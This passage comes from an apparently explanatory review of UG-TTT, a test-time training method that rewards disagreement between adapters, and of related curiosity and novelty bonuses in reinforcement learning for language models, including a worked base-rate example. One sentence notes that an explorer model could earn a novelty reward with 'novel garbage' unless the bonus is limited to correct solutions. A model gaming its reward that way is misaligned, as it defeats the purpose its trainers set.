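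None of UG-TTT's four results improved on the best known result, so it made no discoveries by Yuksekgonul and colleagues' definition. On AC1, its score of 0.6406 corresponds to an upper bound of 1.561, which is weaker than the best human bound of 1.510. It also fell short of the best human results on AC2 and the Erdős problem, and it matched the best known packing on CP26.

TTT-Discover's full runs used 25,600 solutions, about 67 times UG-TTT's 384. With the same eight-billion-parameter model, they beat UG-TTT on three problems and tied on CP26. Riaz and colleagues present the tie as a large reduction in the number of solutions needed, but TTT-Discover may have found its packing long before the end of the run.

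### What caused the improvement

Riaz and colleagues ran each condition once, with one random seed, so some of these small gains could be luck. The counts of winning approaches are also weaker evidence than they look. The researchers identified the winning approach after the runs, and any two runs of a search are likely to favour somewhat different approaches. The system also builds new solutions from earlier ones, so the 30 best solutions are not independent, and many of them may come from a single good idea.

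The gain on AC2 also depends on whether UG-TTT is set to cut short the reasoning of solutions with little disagreement. Riaz and colleagues left this feature on for AC1 and CP26, but turned it off for the other two problems after finding that it lowered the scores there. With the feature on, UG-TTT scored 0.8415 on AC2, below the baseline.

To find out what mattered, they removed the regulariser on CP26, and the best score fell to 2.6302, the same as the baseline. They say the disagreement bonus also disappeared, because the adapters had become almost identical. If so, the test removed both the regulariser and the bonus, and we can't tell which of them helped.

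I would expect something slightly different from the published formula, in which the bonus should not disappear.

Dividing by the standard deviation in step 4 gives the bonus the same typical size however small the disagreement is, unless the program treats tiny differences as zero. Without the regulariser, the model may have kept receiving a bonus for differences that were mostly noise.

An informative run would keep the five adapters distinct without rewarding disagreement, because distinct adapters that take turns writing solutions should produce more variety than near-copies even without that reward. Riaz and colleagues also describe the baseline inconsistently, as one adapter in some places and five in others. If it had only one, the two systems also differ in how many adapters write solutions.

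UG-TTT therefore provides modest evidence that keeping adapters different helps a search stay varied. Because nobody labelled any token or step as new, it provides no evidence about the uncertainty of new steps.

### Other rewards for curiosity and disagreement

Many researchers reward language models for exploring, partly because the usual reward depends only on the final answer, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses based on entropy, novelty in a model's hidden states, and several other signals. These bonuses often help, but few of the experiments measure newness and uncertainty separately.

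Dai and colleagues give a bonus for the average surprisal of a solution, which raised a four-billion-parameter model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. With this bonus, a solution counts as new because the model found it improbable, so newness and uncertainty are linked by definition. They first tried counting how often the model wrote similar solutions, a more independent measure, but their method placed most solutions in the same few groups.

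Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Know When to Explore*, say that on hard problems, answers with low certainty are more likely to be exploratory and novel. Their example is a question about square triangular numbers that a model failed in all 32 attempts. Of two wrong answers, the less certain one proposed using Pell's equation, and the other proposed brute force. Pell's equation was a better idea, and perhaps an unusual one for this model, but it is the textbook method for this question and almost certainly appeared in the training data.

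*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) rewards disagreement between whole models. It trains one model to write questions that three solvers answer differently. Another model trained on those questions gained an average of 1.34 percentage points on competition mathematics but lost 0.6 on grade-school problems. Two of the three solvers were the same model at different temperatures, so part of their disagreement was sampling noise. The third was a smaller model from another family, which may have disagreed because it got more questions wrong. The method finds questions that are useful for training, but they do not necessarily contain anything new.

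A bonus for novelty can also do harm. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, trained a small network to predict the output of a fixed random network from the language model's hidden states. They used its prediction error to measure novelty, because the error is large for solutions unlike those the small network has already processed. Adding this error directly to the reward as a bonus made solutions more diverse but slightly lowered mathematics scores and damaged general knowledge.

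Punjwani and Goldblum avoided the damage by giving the bonus to a separate "explorer" model and training a second model on the explorer's correct solutions. They also restricted the bonus to correct solutions, because otherwise the explorer could earn reward with "novel garbage". UG-TTT has no such restriction, so it also gives a bonus to failed solutions with a lot of disagreement. *Count Counts* (2025), which presents its bonus as a measure of cumulative epistemic uncertainty, has to filter out similar noise. On mathematics problems without external tools, it ignores any Python code the model writes, since the code is irrelevant to the task.

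*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the same kind of prediction error for the opposite purpose, to keep a model away from unfamiliar outputs. Both uses can make sense. Many bad attempts are acceptable in a search for new step functions because a program checks each one, but without a reliable check, there is good reason to avoid unfamiliar outputs.

### Uncertain steps that are not new

A search that follows uncertainty relies on uncertain steps tending to be new, which doesn't follow from new steps tending to be uncertain. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 1% of 10,000 reasoning steps are new, and that a measure of epistemic uncertainty flags half of the new steps but only 6.6% of the familiar ones. It would flag 50 new steps and about 653 familiar ones, so only about 7% of the flagged steps would be new.

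| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Familiar | 653 | 9,247 | 9,900 |
| Total | 703 | 9,297 | 10,000 |

A new step is more than seven times as likely as a familiar one to be flagged. Yet only 50 of the 703 flagged steps, or about 7%, are new. The rest could be half-remembered facts, rare function names or mistakes.

Whether 7% is good enough depends on how hard it is to check each step. Picking steps at random would find one new step in 100, so following the flags makes the search seven times as efficient. That is useful if a program can test each candidate in a second, but a flag is a poor basis for telling a mathematician that a step is original, because 93% of flagged steps are not new.

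The result also depends heavily on how common new steps are. If 20% of the steps were new, as might happen in work on an open problem, the same measure would flag 1,000 new steps and 528 familiar ones, so about 65% of the flagged steps would be new. UG-TTT selects 7% of the tokens in every solution, even if the solution contains nothing new.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to label reasoning steps as new by an independent method and then compare their epistemic uncertainty with that of familiar steps. Such a study would also have to match the steps for total entropy, because disagreement can never exceed total entropy and the two often rise together. Otherwise, new steps might show more disagreement only because they tend to begin at uncertain positions, and familiar steps that begin with "wait" or "suppose" could show just as much.

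Three existing results come close to answering this question. Merrill and colleagues found higher surprisal at continuations that were absent from the training data, but surprisal mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Dai and colleagues found more disagreement on less familiar collections of questions, but they compared whole collections, not individual reasoning steps. Riaz and colleagues report disagreement at particular tokens, but the tokens they mention are the names of standard library functions.

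Some measures of newness could supply more independent labels. *ExTra* (2026) uses the distance between sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as lists of numbers. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) measures newness at each token, using the error of a small network that predicts the model's deeper layers. But an embedding of a whole solution can miss the one line that matters, as Dai and colleagues' failed attempt at counting suggests, and a prediction error may be large because the text is difficult rather than new.
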